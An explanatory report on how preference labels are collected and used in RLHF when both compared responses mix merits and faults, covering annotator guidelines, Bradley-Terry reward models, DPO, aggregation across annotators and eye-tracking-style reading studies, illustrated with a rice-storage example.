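# What a Preference Label Means When Both Responses Mix Good and Bad Parts

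## How two responses become one label, and the label a training signal

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person judged better as a whole. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, collect many of these labels and train their models on them to write more of what people preferred. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who give the labels, called annotators, are often paid contractors working from written instructions.

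Most of the responses that annotators compare have both good and bad parts or qualities. Annotators weigh these to decide which response is better, but the label records only which one they picked.

Take an invented case. A user asks how to store cooked rice, and a model writes two responses. Suppose that each part of each response has a known value to the user:

| Response | Part | Value |
|---|---|---|
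| A | Cool the rice quickly | +2 |
| A | Refrigerate it in a shallow container | +2 |
| A | Reheat it until steaming | +1 |
| A | It keeps for ten days (wrong) | −2 |
| B | Refrigerate it soon | +1 |
| B | Eat it within a day | +1 |

Response A has more good advice, but it also has an error that could make someone ill. Response B has little advice, all of it sound. An annotator who adds up the values of the parts prefers A, by 3 to 2, while one who judges each response by its worst part prefers B. Each annotator uses a combining rule, a way of turning judgements of parts into one overall judgement. The two annotators agree about every part of both responses, but a dataset that records only "A" or "B" doesn't show that they agree.

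### The answers an annotator may give

In the simplest format, the annotator must pick a winner. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of how far people and AI judges agree about models in many languages, came close to this. Its annotators could call two responses equal only if necessary, and they had to use the same option when they could not analyse a pair or when both responses were garbage. Under a rule that dealt directly with mixed responses, an annotator could choose a response with only 30 to 40 per cent relevant material, repeated content or small spelling mistakes, provided that the other response was worthless. The label for such a pair looks like any other, even though the winning response is poor. The study recovered some of the lost detail by asking annotators to record 20 to 35 seconds of speech explaining each choice.

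Other projects split the tie into two options. In *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023), a study of which prompts are most worth showing to human evaluators, annotators could answer "both good" or "both bad". In *Aya Model* (2024), Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues adopted very similar instructions to evaluate a model covering 101 languages, though they wanted ties used sparingly and added an option for incomprehensible prompts. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) includes "Tie" and "Both Fail" among its options. For the rice question, someone who finds A dangerous and B too thin to be useful would answer "both bad", while someone who finds each of them useful on balance would answer "both good". A plain tie would merge these two opinions.

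Annotators often use these options when they have them. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, collected 1,500 human comparisons to check an automatic scorer. Annotators called 36.5 per cent of the pairs ties and put another 8.3 per cent under "both bad / cannot judge". A forced choice would have recorded all of these pairs as wins that looked the same as any other. The share of ties is probably higher than it would be for open-ended chat, because each question had a reference answer and two competent models will often both reach it.

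Annotators can also rate how strong their preference is. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset from the chip company Nvidia with more than 40,000 comparisons on a six-step scale, which runs from "much better" through "better" to "slightly better" in each direction. The scale has no midpoint, only a separate option for pairs in which neither response is valid. Annotators who considered two responses tied had to mark the shorter one as slightly better, so some of the "slightly better" labels reflect only length.

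*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used rankings to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Annotators first rated the overall quality of each response individually from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for specific faults, such as giving harmful advice. They then ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt and were encouraged to mark ties where quality was similar. This is a quick way to collect comparisons, since a ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. OpenAI then trained the reward model on the rankings alone.

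### What annotators are to put first

Instructions differ even more in what they ask annotators to value, and this is where the meaning of a label comes from.

In the unusually detailed HelpSteer3 guidelines, Wang and colleagues asked annotators to consider overall helpfulness first, then correctness and completeness, then clarity. Annotators were to consider length and complexity of language only when the responses were otherwise equal. They were to base the strength of their preference on the gap between the two responses on a five-point helpfulness scale: up to one point for "slightly better", one to two for "better", and two or more for "much better". A gap of exactly one or two points therefore fits two labels.

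An annotator should choose "better" in at least two different situations. In the first, the winner is misleading or ignores some of the instructions, but the loser is completely wrong. In the second, both responses are correct, but one is significantly clearer or better formatted. The winner is a mixed response with a serious fault in the first situation, but may have no fault in the second. "Much better" similarly applies when one response is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake, or when the two differ greatly in readability.

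Under the guidelines, errors count by their impact rather than their number. In one example, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One response correctly names Spain but gets the date and city of the final wrong. The other gets the date and city right but names England. The response with two errors is preferred because the user asked about the winner.

By that standard, A's one error about rice could outweigh its three good tips, since the storage time is what a user is most likely to act on. If the annotator considers the error major and B entirely correct, the right label is "B is much better". But B doesn't say how to cool the rice, and an annotator who minds the omission might grade it only "mostly correct", which allows a small amount of missing information. A can't receive that grade because it contains a false statement, so it is "partially correct" at best. If the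 helpfulness scores follow these grades, they differ by one point, which makes B "slightly better" or "better". A careful annotator could therefore defend any of the three preference strengths for this pair under the same rules.

The Aya instructions are much shorter. Üstün and colleagues told annotators that fulfilling the task accurately mattered most, followed by grammar, then whether the text made sense, then creativity, where personal taste could play a part. No rule covers a response that fulfils most of the task and gets one thing badly wrong. If an annotator decided that both rice responses fulfilled the task, grammar would decide the label, and a label for A might mean only that A had fewer grammatical mistakes. That ordering is reasonable for a model writing in languages with little training data. In one Russian example, the Aya response was longer and fuller but so full of mistakes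 that annotators preferred a shorter one from a rival model. Still, the ordering leaves a lot to each annotator's judgment. When annotators repeated part of the evaluation, on 100 prompts in each of five languages, the new labels matched the old ones 67.4 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.38.

Sun and colleagues used a stricter order, in which annotators judged correctness first and considered length, fluency, politeness and formatting only when the responses were otherwise equal. Annotators also saw the reference answer. If it gave a safe storage time for rice, B would presumably win, however good A's advice on cooling was. The rule suits this benchmark because each question's answer is a number, an option, or a yes or no. It helps less with a response that is three-quarters right, because "more correct"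 could mean having more true statements or fewer false ones.

The clearest case of one pair earning opposite labels comes from InstructGPT. While annotators were labelling the training data, OpenAI asked them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations it reversed the order. The evaluation instructions contain an explicit rule for mixed cases. Annotators should usually rate the more truthful and harmless output higher, but they should favour the more helpful one if three conditions all hold:

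- it is much more helpful than the other
- it is only slightly less truthful or harmless
- the task does not seem to belong to a high-stakes domain, such as medical or legal advice

Response A would have a good chance of winning under the training instructions. Under the evaluation instructions it would probably lose, because telling someone that rice keeps for ten days is more than slightly untruthful, which is enough to rule out the exception. The result could change this way even if the same annotator had the same opinion of all six parts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explains that the instructions changed because the team really cared about truthfulness and harmlessness, but putting them first in training would have required difficult design decisions, such as when a model should refuse, which the team left for later.

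In the helpfulness half of Anthropic's dataset for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers chose the more helpful response. In the other half, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response, so a choice of A counted against A. Anyone who uses such data has to know which question the annotator was answering, because the choice alone does not show it.

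### From labels to a reward model

Cleaning the labels before training affects mixed pairs more than most. Wang and colleagues gathered three to five judgements of each pair, scored from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), and kept the three that agreed most. If those three still differed by more than two points, they discarded the pair as too subjective or as one where annotators had missed something. Otherwise they averaged the scores and rounded the result. They kept pairs with a final score of zero in the public dataset but did not train the reward model on them.

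Suppose one annotator adds up the parts of the rice responses and calls A slightly better (−1), while two others are alarmed by the ten days and call B better (+2). The scores differ by three points, so the filter removes the pair. The annotators made no mistake but combined the parts by different rules, and the filter removes such pairs along with those scored carelessly. The dataset's weighted kappa of 0.89 is far above Aya's, but it was calculated after this filtering, and it counts scores that are close but not equal as partial agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute the high agreement partly to the filtering.

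Anthropic left out comparisons in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest available preference, and OpenAI dropped ties. Each choice is sensible, since a near-tie gives little information about which response is better, but it makes pairs whose merits and faults nearly balance the most likely to drop out of training.

The surviving labels usually go into a reward model, which is a model trained to give any response a score. The standard recipe rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for predicting the outcome of paired comparisons. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, sets it out as follows. Each item has a hidden positive strength, and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined. Writing each strength as e raised to a score r gives

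P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If r(A) is 3 and r(B) is 2, the difference is 1 and the formula predicts that A wins 73 per cent of the time. Scores of 103 and 102 would give the same prediction, because only the difference counts. The score therefore has no natural zero: it ranks A against B without implying that either is good.

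The formula also assumes that each response has one underlying strength and that votes for the weaker response are noise. If 73 per cent of annotators chose A, their votes would fit a strength for A that is 1 higher than B's, whether the other 27 per cent had read carelessly or had thought hard and judged each response by its worst part.

To build the reward model, engineers take a language model and replace its final layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. The model reads the prompt with each response in turn and produces two scores. Training then lowers the following loss, averaged over all the labelled pairs:

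loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the model scores A at 3 and B at 2, the loss is 0.31 when the label favors A and 1.31 when it favors B. The correction is proportional to the probability the model gave to the other label, so it is also larger for B (0.73) than for A (0.27). Each correction raises the score of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Because each score applies to a whole response, a label for B lowers A's score even though A contains three good pieces of advice.

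OpenAI's reward model for InstructGPT had 6 billion parameters and learned from rankings on about 33,000 prompts. The team put all the pairs from one prompt into the same training batch, because the model overfitted when the pairs were shuffled as independent examples. The model correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of the choices made by the annotators who supplied its training data, and 69.6 per cent of those made by other annotators. The training annotators agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. The reward model therefore matched a label about as often as another annotator would, but failed to predict more than a quarter of the labels.

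Strength of preference seldom survives this stage. Lambert reports that the most common practice is to reduce it to "chosen" and "rejected", so that "much better" and "slightly better" become the same label. Meta tried to keep the information in its Llama 2 models by subtracting a margin m inside the sigmoid:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

Strong preferences had a larger m, which required a wider gap between the scores. Meta removed the term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing benefits.

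### From scores to a changed model

In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats over many batches of prompts. The reward model takes the annotators' place, scoring responses that no person has read.

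A reward model is only reliable on text that resembles what it learned from, and a language model chasing its score can drift towards odd responses that score well and read badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a prompt x and a response y, the quantity to maximize is

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model being trained assigns to the response, π_ref(y|x) is the probability the frozen starting model assigns to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For InstructGPT, OpenAI set β to 0.02 and used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to those of the original GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time. By then they had switched to the evaluation instructions, so they judged the model by different criteria from those used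 to label its training data.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. As Lambert shows, the derivation starts from the penalized objective above, whose best possible solution has a known form: the starting model's probabilities, reweighted in favour of high-reward responses. Turning that relation around expresses the reward through the probabilities:

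r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The term Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one, and nobody can compute it in practice, because that would mean summing over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, and two responses to the same prompt share the same Z(x), so it cancels. What remains is a loss that applies directly to the language model:

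loss = −log sigmoid( β log( π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x) ) − β log( π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x) ) )

At the start of training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero, the predicted chance of the chosen response winning is one half, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose the label says B, and training doubles the probability of B while halving that of A. With β at 0.1, the value Sun and colleagues used in their DPO training, the predicted chance rises only to 53 per cent and the loss falls to 0.63, so training keeps pushing the two probabilities apart. In its standard form, DPO treats every labelled pair the same, whether the annotator found the choice obvious or was close to guessing.

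DPO is simpler to run than reinforcement learning because it works from a fixed set of pairs and needs no fresh responses during training. Lambert reads the published comparisons as showing that reinforcement learning does slightly better and that the choice of data matters more than the choice of algorithm. With either method, everything the model learns from a pair comes from which response won.

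### Human comparisons in 2026

People now supply only part of this signal. Lambert (edition of 29 November 2026) reports that most of the popular public datasets for DPO and related methods contain labels from a strong language model instead of a person. Academic studies have found that such labels work about as well as human ones, but the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

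Like a human annotator, an AI judge has to combine several qualities into one label. One widely copied judging prompt, from the chatbot evaluation MT-Bench, lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider, but gives no rule for weighing them against each other. Some recent datasets are labelled without judging individual pairs. The developers of two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, took their chosen responses from a model with 32 billion parameters and their rejected ones from a much smaller model of the same family, so "chosen" in that data means that the larger model wrote the response.

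For mathematics, code and other work with checkable answers, developers increasingly use automatic checks as the reward. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, needs no preference labels. Developers still use preference training for tasks that have no such check. Wang and colleagues give the example of writing an engaging story, where people care about creativity, pace and plot. The rice question is partly checkable. A program could compare A's figure of ten days with a trusted source and mark it wrong, but it would still need a combining rule to decide whether that error outweighs the rest of A's advice.

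## Formal models of how good and bad parts are combined

In the rice example, response A has parts worth +2, +2, +1 and −2, and response B has two parts worth +1 each. Four simple combining rules give these results, with the Bradley-Terry formula supplying the chances:

| Combining rule | A | B | Winner | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the parts | 3 | 2 | A | 0.73 |
| Average of the parts | 0.75 | 1 | B | 0.44 |
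| Worst part | −2 | 1 | B | 0.05 |
| Accuracy first, the rest to break ties | one false claim | none | B | 0 if the annotator makes no slips |

The chances are only roughly comparable across rules, because averages tend to lie closer together than sums, and the Bradley-Terry model gives nearly even odds when the gap is small.

The rules also reward different changes to a response. Adding a minor tip worth +0.5 to A raises its sum to 3.5, lowers its average to 0.7, and leaves its worst part at −2. Adding three more tips worth +2 each instead raises the sum to 9 and the average to about 1.3, so A wins under both of those rules. It still loses under the worst-part rule, where only removing or correcting the ten-day claim would help. The worst-part rule makes most sense where one mistake ruins the whole response, as in a chain of mathematical reasoning.

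Economists call the accuracy-first rule lexicographic because it ranks options the way a dictionary orders words, by the first letter and then the next. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) defines the rule for a list of reward functions in order of priority. One option beats another if it scores higher on some function and the two are equal on every function above it. *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (2021) points out that an option that is marginally worse on the most important quality loses even if it is much better on the next one. If A's only error were a container depth off by a centimetre, B would still win.

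The choice therefore depends heavily on how finely the annotator measures accuracy. An annotator who checks only for dangerous errors would consider the two responses tied on accuracy despite the wrong depth, and would choose A for its fuller advice.

A single label is not enough to tell whether an annotator's choice came from their rule for combining the parts or from the values they gave those parts. An annotator could choose B because they average the values, judge by the worst part, or put accuracy first. An annotator who adds the values could also choose B if they score the ten-day error at −4, which lowers A's total to 1.

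### What one label reveals about an annotator's weights

Researchers who try to infer values from choices usually settle the rule by assumption. They suppose that the person gives each quality a fixed weight and adds up the results:

r(response) = w₁ × quality 1 + w₂ × quality 2 + … = w · ψ(response)

Here w is the list of weights and ψ is the list of the response's scores on each quality. If the annotator makes no mistakes, a label for A over B implies only that

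w · (ψ(A) − ψ(B)) ≥ 0

*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) describes the label geometrically, as confining the weights to one side of a flat boundary. Every set of weights on that side remains possible.

The rice responses can be scored on two qualities, good advice and error. A has 5 points of good advice and 2 of error, while B has 2 points of good advice and no error. An annotator prefers A if 5 × w(advice) − 2 × w(error) is more than 2 × w(advice), which means that a point of error weighs less than 1.5 times as much as a point of good advice. A label for B means that the ratio is above 1.5, but doesn't show whether it is 1.6 or 100.

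A second pair can narrow this down. Suppose the annotator who chose B then accepts one point of error in exchange for three extra points of good advice. That choice puts the ratio below 3, so the two labels together place it between 1.5 and 3. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), a thesis on how robots can learn what people want, describes the general procedure, in which each choice leaves a set of feasible weights and the learner keeps the overlap of all the sets.

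Both of these pairs are mixed. If one response has more good advice and fewer errors, every annotator with sensible weights will choose it, and the label gives no information about the exchange rate between good advice and errors. For this reason, designers of choice surveys leave such options out. In *Patient preferences for key organizational features of primary cardiovascular care in Quebec*, patients chose among imaginary clinics, and the researchers made sure that no clinic in a set was at least as good as another in every respect.

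Mixed pairs can be hard to judge, though. An annotator who weighs errors about 1.5 times as heavily as good advice will find the rice responses almost equal, while one who weighs them four times as heavily will find the choice easy. Close choices seem to take more effort. *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* reports that people took longer over difficult choices and made them less consistently, although difficulty explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in inconsistency.

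Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, worked out which comparisons a robot should put to a person, given that close calls are hard. Their example of a bad question is whether the robot should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. They measure the value of a question as

information gained = uncertainty about the answer − the person's own uncertainty when answering

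If the two options are nearly equal under every plausible set of weights, the answer is a coin toss for both the robot and the person, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If half of the plausible sets of weights clearly favour one option and half clearly favour the other, the robot can't predict the answer but the person is sure of it, so the gain is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. By this measure, the best pairs of responses set a large merit against a large fault, so that annotators with different weights would each find the choice clear but would disagree with each other.

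A tie on a mixed pair can be more informative than a win. An annotator who sincerely calls the rice responses equal has a ratio of about 1.5, whereas a win for either response sets only an upper or a lower limit on the ratio. Dropping ties before training, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, discards this information.

Random errors by annotators can also make preference labels more informative. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the options, while comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise also reveal the size of the gaps between them. With this noise, annotators choose A over B 73 per cent of the time if the gap is 1 and 95 per cent of the time if it is 3, whereas perfect annotators would choose A every time in both cases. Skalse and colleagues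 stress that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data, in which every pair recurs many times. Real datasets have one label or a handful for each pair, and nobody knows how much of the disagreement is random.

### Sums of rewards and regret

So far this report has treated each response as a whole. Much of the theory of learning from preferences comes from reinforcement learning, where people compare sequences of behaviour, such as two short clips of a car crossing a grid. At every step the agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward. The learner tries to infer the rewards from which clip the person preferred.

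Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compare two accounts of where such preferences come from. Almost all earlier work assumed that people go by partial return, the sum of the rewards within the stretch:

P(1 beats 2) = sigmoid( sum of rewards in 1 − sum of rewards in 2 )

Their alternative is regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones available. Write V\*(s) for the most reward the agent can expect from state s onwards, and Q\*(s, a) for what it can expect if it takes action a now and acts perfectly afterwards. Then

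regret = sum over steps of [ V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) ]

P(1 beats 2) = sigmoid( regret of 2 − regret of 1 )

A perfect decision adds nothing to regret, and any other decision adds a positive amount. If actions have certain outcomes, the total simplifies to

regret = V\*(start) − ( sum of rewards + V\*(end) )

so regret takes account of where the stretch leaves the agent, which partial return ignores.

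In their main example, an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. One path takes two steps towards the goal and another takes two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts an even split. The path towards the goal has a regret of 0, while the other has a regret of 4 because the agent has spent two steps and ended two steps further away. The regret model predicts that people will choose the path towards the goal 98 per cent of the time.

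In another example, one car scrapes a wall while escaping a crash, and a second car speeds towards the wall. The second car has the higher sum of rewards because its clip ends before it crashes.

Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if, given unlimited labels, every reward function that fits the labels best leads to the same optimal behaviour as the true one. Unlimited labels here means that every pair of stretches of a given length is compared infinitely often. Their central theorem is that the regret model is identifiable, with or without noise. This follows because stretches made up entirely of optimal decisions have zero regret and all others have more, so the top-ranked stretches show which actions are optimal in each state.

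Partial return fails this test in three situations:

- **Preferences without noise.** A safe action always earns 0, while a risky one earns either −10 or a prize, with equal probability. With a prize of 11 the gamble is worth taking, and with a prize of 9 it isn't. Someone who goes by partial return ranks the outcomes the same way in both cases (prize, safe, loss), so the labels can't show which action is better.
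- **Tasks that can end early.** Adding a constant to the reward for every step leaves all comparisons between stretches of equal length unchanged. But if the constant turns −1 per step into +1, the best plan is to avoid the goal for ever.
- **Stretches of a single step.** The discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one, doesn't affect the comparison. The labels therefore carry no information about it, even though it can change which behaviour is best.

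These proofs show which labels would be most useful if people produced them in a given way, but experiments are needed to test whether people do. The regret model assumes that annotators can recognise a good decision, and that they prefer a sound decision with an unlucky outcome to a foolish one that turned out well.

The two models give the same result when both stretches start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. V\*(end) is then zero because nothing can follow the end of the task, and V\*(start) cancels because it is the same for both stretches. Complete responses to the same prompt, such as the two about rice, meet these conditions if each sentence counts as a step. Suppose a response can have up to four sentences and the best possible sentence is always worth +2, so the best response is worth 8. A's regret is 8 − 3 = 5, including 4 for the ten-day claim.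 B's regret is 8 − 2 = 6, including 4 for stopping two sentences early. The difference is 1 in A's favour, so A is preferred 73 per cent of the time, as under the sum rule.

In practice, developers who train language models on preference labels treat the whole response as one action. Under the regret model, V\* depends only on the prompt and cancels from the comparison, which leaves a difference between two scores, as in the usual loss. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, show that the standard algorithm is therefore compatible with both the partial return and regret models, and only the meaning of the score changes. The score is the reward for that response under partial return, whereas under regret it measures how close the response comes to the best one available, counting everything that may follow.

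Whether the score represents reward or regret matters in a conversation with several turns. A response that asks how long the rice has been out contains no advice, but it may lead to a better answer. If the score is a reward for one turn, a developer should add up the scores over the conversation, using a discount factor that can't be learned from the labels. If it reflects regret, choosing the highest-scoring response at each turn is the right policy, as long as the annotator took later turns into account. Training on whole conversations is still uncommon, and Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) note in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that most language-model training uses single-step decisions, which effectively removes the differences between the preference models.

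When the identifiability result is applied to text, with a whole response as the action, it concerns only which responses are best for a prompt. It doesn't help with credit assignment, since a learner could rank every possible response correctly without knowing that the ten-day claim made A lose the comparison.

### When annotators combine the parts differently

All the models above describe one annotator, but a reward model learns from many, and its input doesn't identify who gave each label. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects the labels but is not part of the reward model's input. Their examples include the annotator's identity, momentary errors of judgement and the question the annotator was answering, and the rule an annotator uses to combine good and bad parts also fits the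 definition.

Suppose that 70 per cent of annotators add up the parts of the rice responses, which puts A ahead by 1, and that 30 per cent go by the worst part, which puts B ahead by 3. With Bradley-Terry noise, the share of labels for A is 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 53 per cent, so the reward model scores A higher. But if the two groups' scores are on the same scale, the average gap is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, which favours B. A stronger preference among the minority wouldn't change the result, because A would still get 51 per cent of the labels even if they put B ahead by 100.

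Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, give an example with the same structure and explain it. When the differences between responses follow a normal distribution, the pooled estimate points in the same direction as a weighted average of the annotators' own weights. Each annotator's share of that average is proportional to p(1 − p), averaged over the pairs, where p is the probability that the annotator chooses a given response. This quantity is largest for annotators who are unsure. On the rice pair, it is about 0.20 for an annotator who adds up the parts and 0.05 for one who judges by the worst part.

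They propose a different training loss that depends only on which response gets more than half of the labels. It recovers the order of the average scores when opinions are spread symmetrically around the average. With simulated annotators modelled on real people, it cut disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12 to 8 per cent. It wouldn't help with the rice pair, where opinion is lopsided and A has the majority.

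Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when there are more than two responses, a reward model trained in the standard way ranks them by Borda count, a score from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the alternatives. The theorem assumes that labels are unlimited and that every pair is equally likely to be compared.

For example, suppose a third response, C, has good advice worth 5.5 and a worse error, worth −3, for a sum of 2.5. Suppose also that 60 per cent of annotators now judge by the worst part and 40 per cent add the parts, with no slips. The majority ranks the responses B, A, C, and the minority ranks them A, C, B.

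| Response | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| B | 60% | – | 60% | 60% |
| C | 0% | 40% | – | 20% |

B wins 60 per cent of the labels against each rival, but A has the highest average win rate and gets the highest score. Under the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores, A would beat B 58 per cent of the time, but it actually wins 40 per cent. Without C in the data, B would come first. Nobody ranks C first, but including it puts A ahead of B because A beats C more reliably than B does.

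Annotators who understood this could exploit it. To get the sound response, B, to the top, the majority would have to falsely label C, the most dangerous response, better than A, which is less dangerous. A's average would then fall to 40 per cent, C's would rise to 50 and B would win with 60.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average score if hidden context shifts each response's score independently and with the same distribution, as ordinary random error might. Mixed responses are unlikely to meet this condition, because switching from adding up the parts to scoring by the worst one lowers B's score only from 2 to 1 but lowers A's from 3 to −2. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because a comparison doesn't record how strongly the annotator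 preferred the chosen response.

How labels are collected also matters. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects pairwise majorities when a single evaluator labels each pair. The Borda result instead assumes that the training data reflect the full division of opinion on every pair, such as the 60–40 split between B and A. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that DPO has the same problem, because it removes the separate reward model without settling whose preferences count.

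Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a test on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, in which annotators answered a different question in each half. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both together. They gave the models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm. One response in each pair was safe, and the other was harmful but often more helpful, which makes it a mixed response. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful response 52 per cent of the time, the one trained on harmlessness 4 per cent, and the combined model 25 per cent.

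Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of one number. A wide range suggests that hidden context affects the labels. When they judged each response by the bottom of its range, the best version preferred the harmful response 13 per cent of the time. It correctly predicted which harmless answers people found more helpful 66 per cent of the time, against 68 per cent for the ordinary combined model. This scoring method resembles the worst-part rule, but it takes the worst case across the annotators' possible standards instead of across the parts of the response.

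### What annotators' judgements are for

Whether a 60–40 split is a problem depends on why developers asked for the labels. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators' judgements: they can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about some fact, or carry authority of their own.

Under extension, the right label for a mixed pair is the one the designers would have given, so developers should choose annotators who agree with them, check labels against their own answers and overrule any that differ. OpenAI's work on InstructGPT mostly fits this approach. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened annotators partly by how often the annotators agreed with them. If the designers add up the parts, a label for B on the rice pair is an error.

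Labels used as evidence can concern either a factual matter or people's preferences. Whether cooked rice keeps for ten days is a factual matter, so developers should ask people who know about food safety, and agreement among them is a good sign. How the public weighs thorough advice against a mistake is a matter of preference, so developers should ask a representative sample and treat the 60–40 split as the result. Recording only that B won would lose the size of the split, and discarding the pair because annotators disagreed, as some data filters do, would lose the whole result.

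If annotators are treated as an authority, a representative group of them would act as a small legislature, and its decision would bind the designers even if they disagreed with it. Coyne doubts that a lone annotator could have this authority, and thinks the developer would also have to consent. Disagreement among annotators would not indicate poor work in this case. Majority rule is a natural starting point for settling it, but it needs a moral defence.

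Some of these roles conflict when combined. A developer can't claim a representative panel's authority after removing the members who disagreed with the company. Vague instructions, such as to make sure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", can also leave annotators unsure whether to apply company policy, their own view or the community's. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why agreement between annotators is often low. Mixed pairs make the problem worse, because annotators may also weigh the qualities differently.

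Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate qualities and choosing a suitable role for each. Judgments of factual accuracy should rest on evidence, style mainly on the designers' preferences, offensiveness on evidence of community standards, and political controversy on authority. For the rice responses, people with relevant knowledge would check the storage time, and the company would decide on tone.

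Someone would still have to combine the results. Coyne does not specify the weighting, but notes that any single reward already contains a weighting and that the same three roles apply to setting it. The exchange rate between good advice and error could be company policy, an estimate from a survey or the decision of a representative panel. If a panel set it above 1.5, B would win, even if the designers preferred A.

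## Experiments on how people choose between mixed responses

All the combining rules above assume that the annotator has read every part of both responses and knows how good each part is. But an annotator may stop reading before the ten-day claim about rice, or read it without realising that it is wrong. Researchers have run experiments on what annotators read, which faults lower their scores, and how the wording and format of a question change their answers.

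### What annotators read before they choose

De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) made the most direct record of annotators' reading in *Tracing How Annotators Think*. They blurred the prompt and both responses, so people had to uncover the text with the mouse, and logged how long the pointer stayed on each word. Their PreferRead dataset covers 1,000 pairs from the helpful half of Anthropic's data, with three people judging each pair. The 300 participants each earned $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs.

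Participants re-read something in 54 per cent of trials. They re-read the response they ended up choosing in 38 per cent, the one they rejected in 25 per cent, and the prompt in 26 per cent. Of those who re-read anything, 74 per cent looked last at their chosen response, perhaps to check it before submitting.

Many participants did not read the responses to the end. They rarely skipped the opening of a response but skipped more later on, especially in the response they rejected. On average, they skipped 22 words of the rejected response and 16 of the chosen one. De Langis and colleagues infer that people often decide partway through reading.

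The order of the parts can therefore affect the label, although none of the combining rules takes order into account. An annotator who stops reading just before the ten-day claim, the last part of response A, sees advice worth 5 points against B's 2. If they add up the parts, with Bradley-Terry noise, they choose A 95 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent if they read all of it. An annotator who stops at the same point but judges by the worst part would call the responses equal, because the lowest value they have seen in each is +1.

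Annotators are more likely to notice an error near the end of the response they are about to choose than a strength near the end of the one they are about to reject. If a response starts badly and the correction comes in the last sentence, they may never see it.

PreferRead can't show how often this happens, because nobody marked where the errors were. People who disagreed about a pair had covered about as much of the text as people who agreed (57 against 58 per cent of the words), so skipping did not visibly harm agreement. But two annotators who both skip the last sentence can agree and both miss an error there. The coverage figures also understate how much people read, because a word counted only if the pointer rested on it for at least 160 milliseconds, and readers pass over words like "the" faster than that.

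The interface probably affected the results too. Some people in a pilot study complained that it slowed them down. Uncovering text takes more effort than reading an ordinary screen, which may encourage skipping. But the sample left out the longest tenth of the items, where people might skip most.

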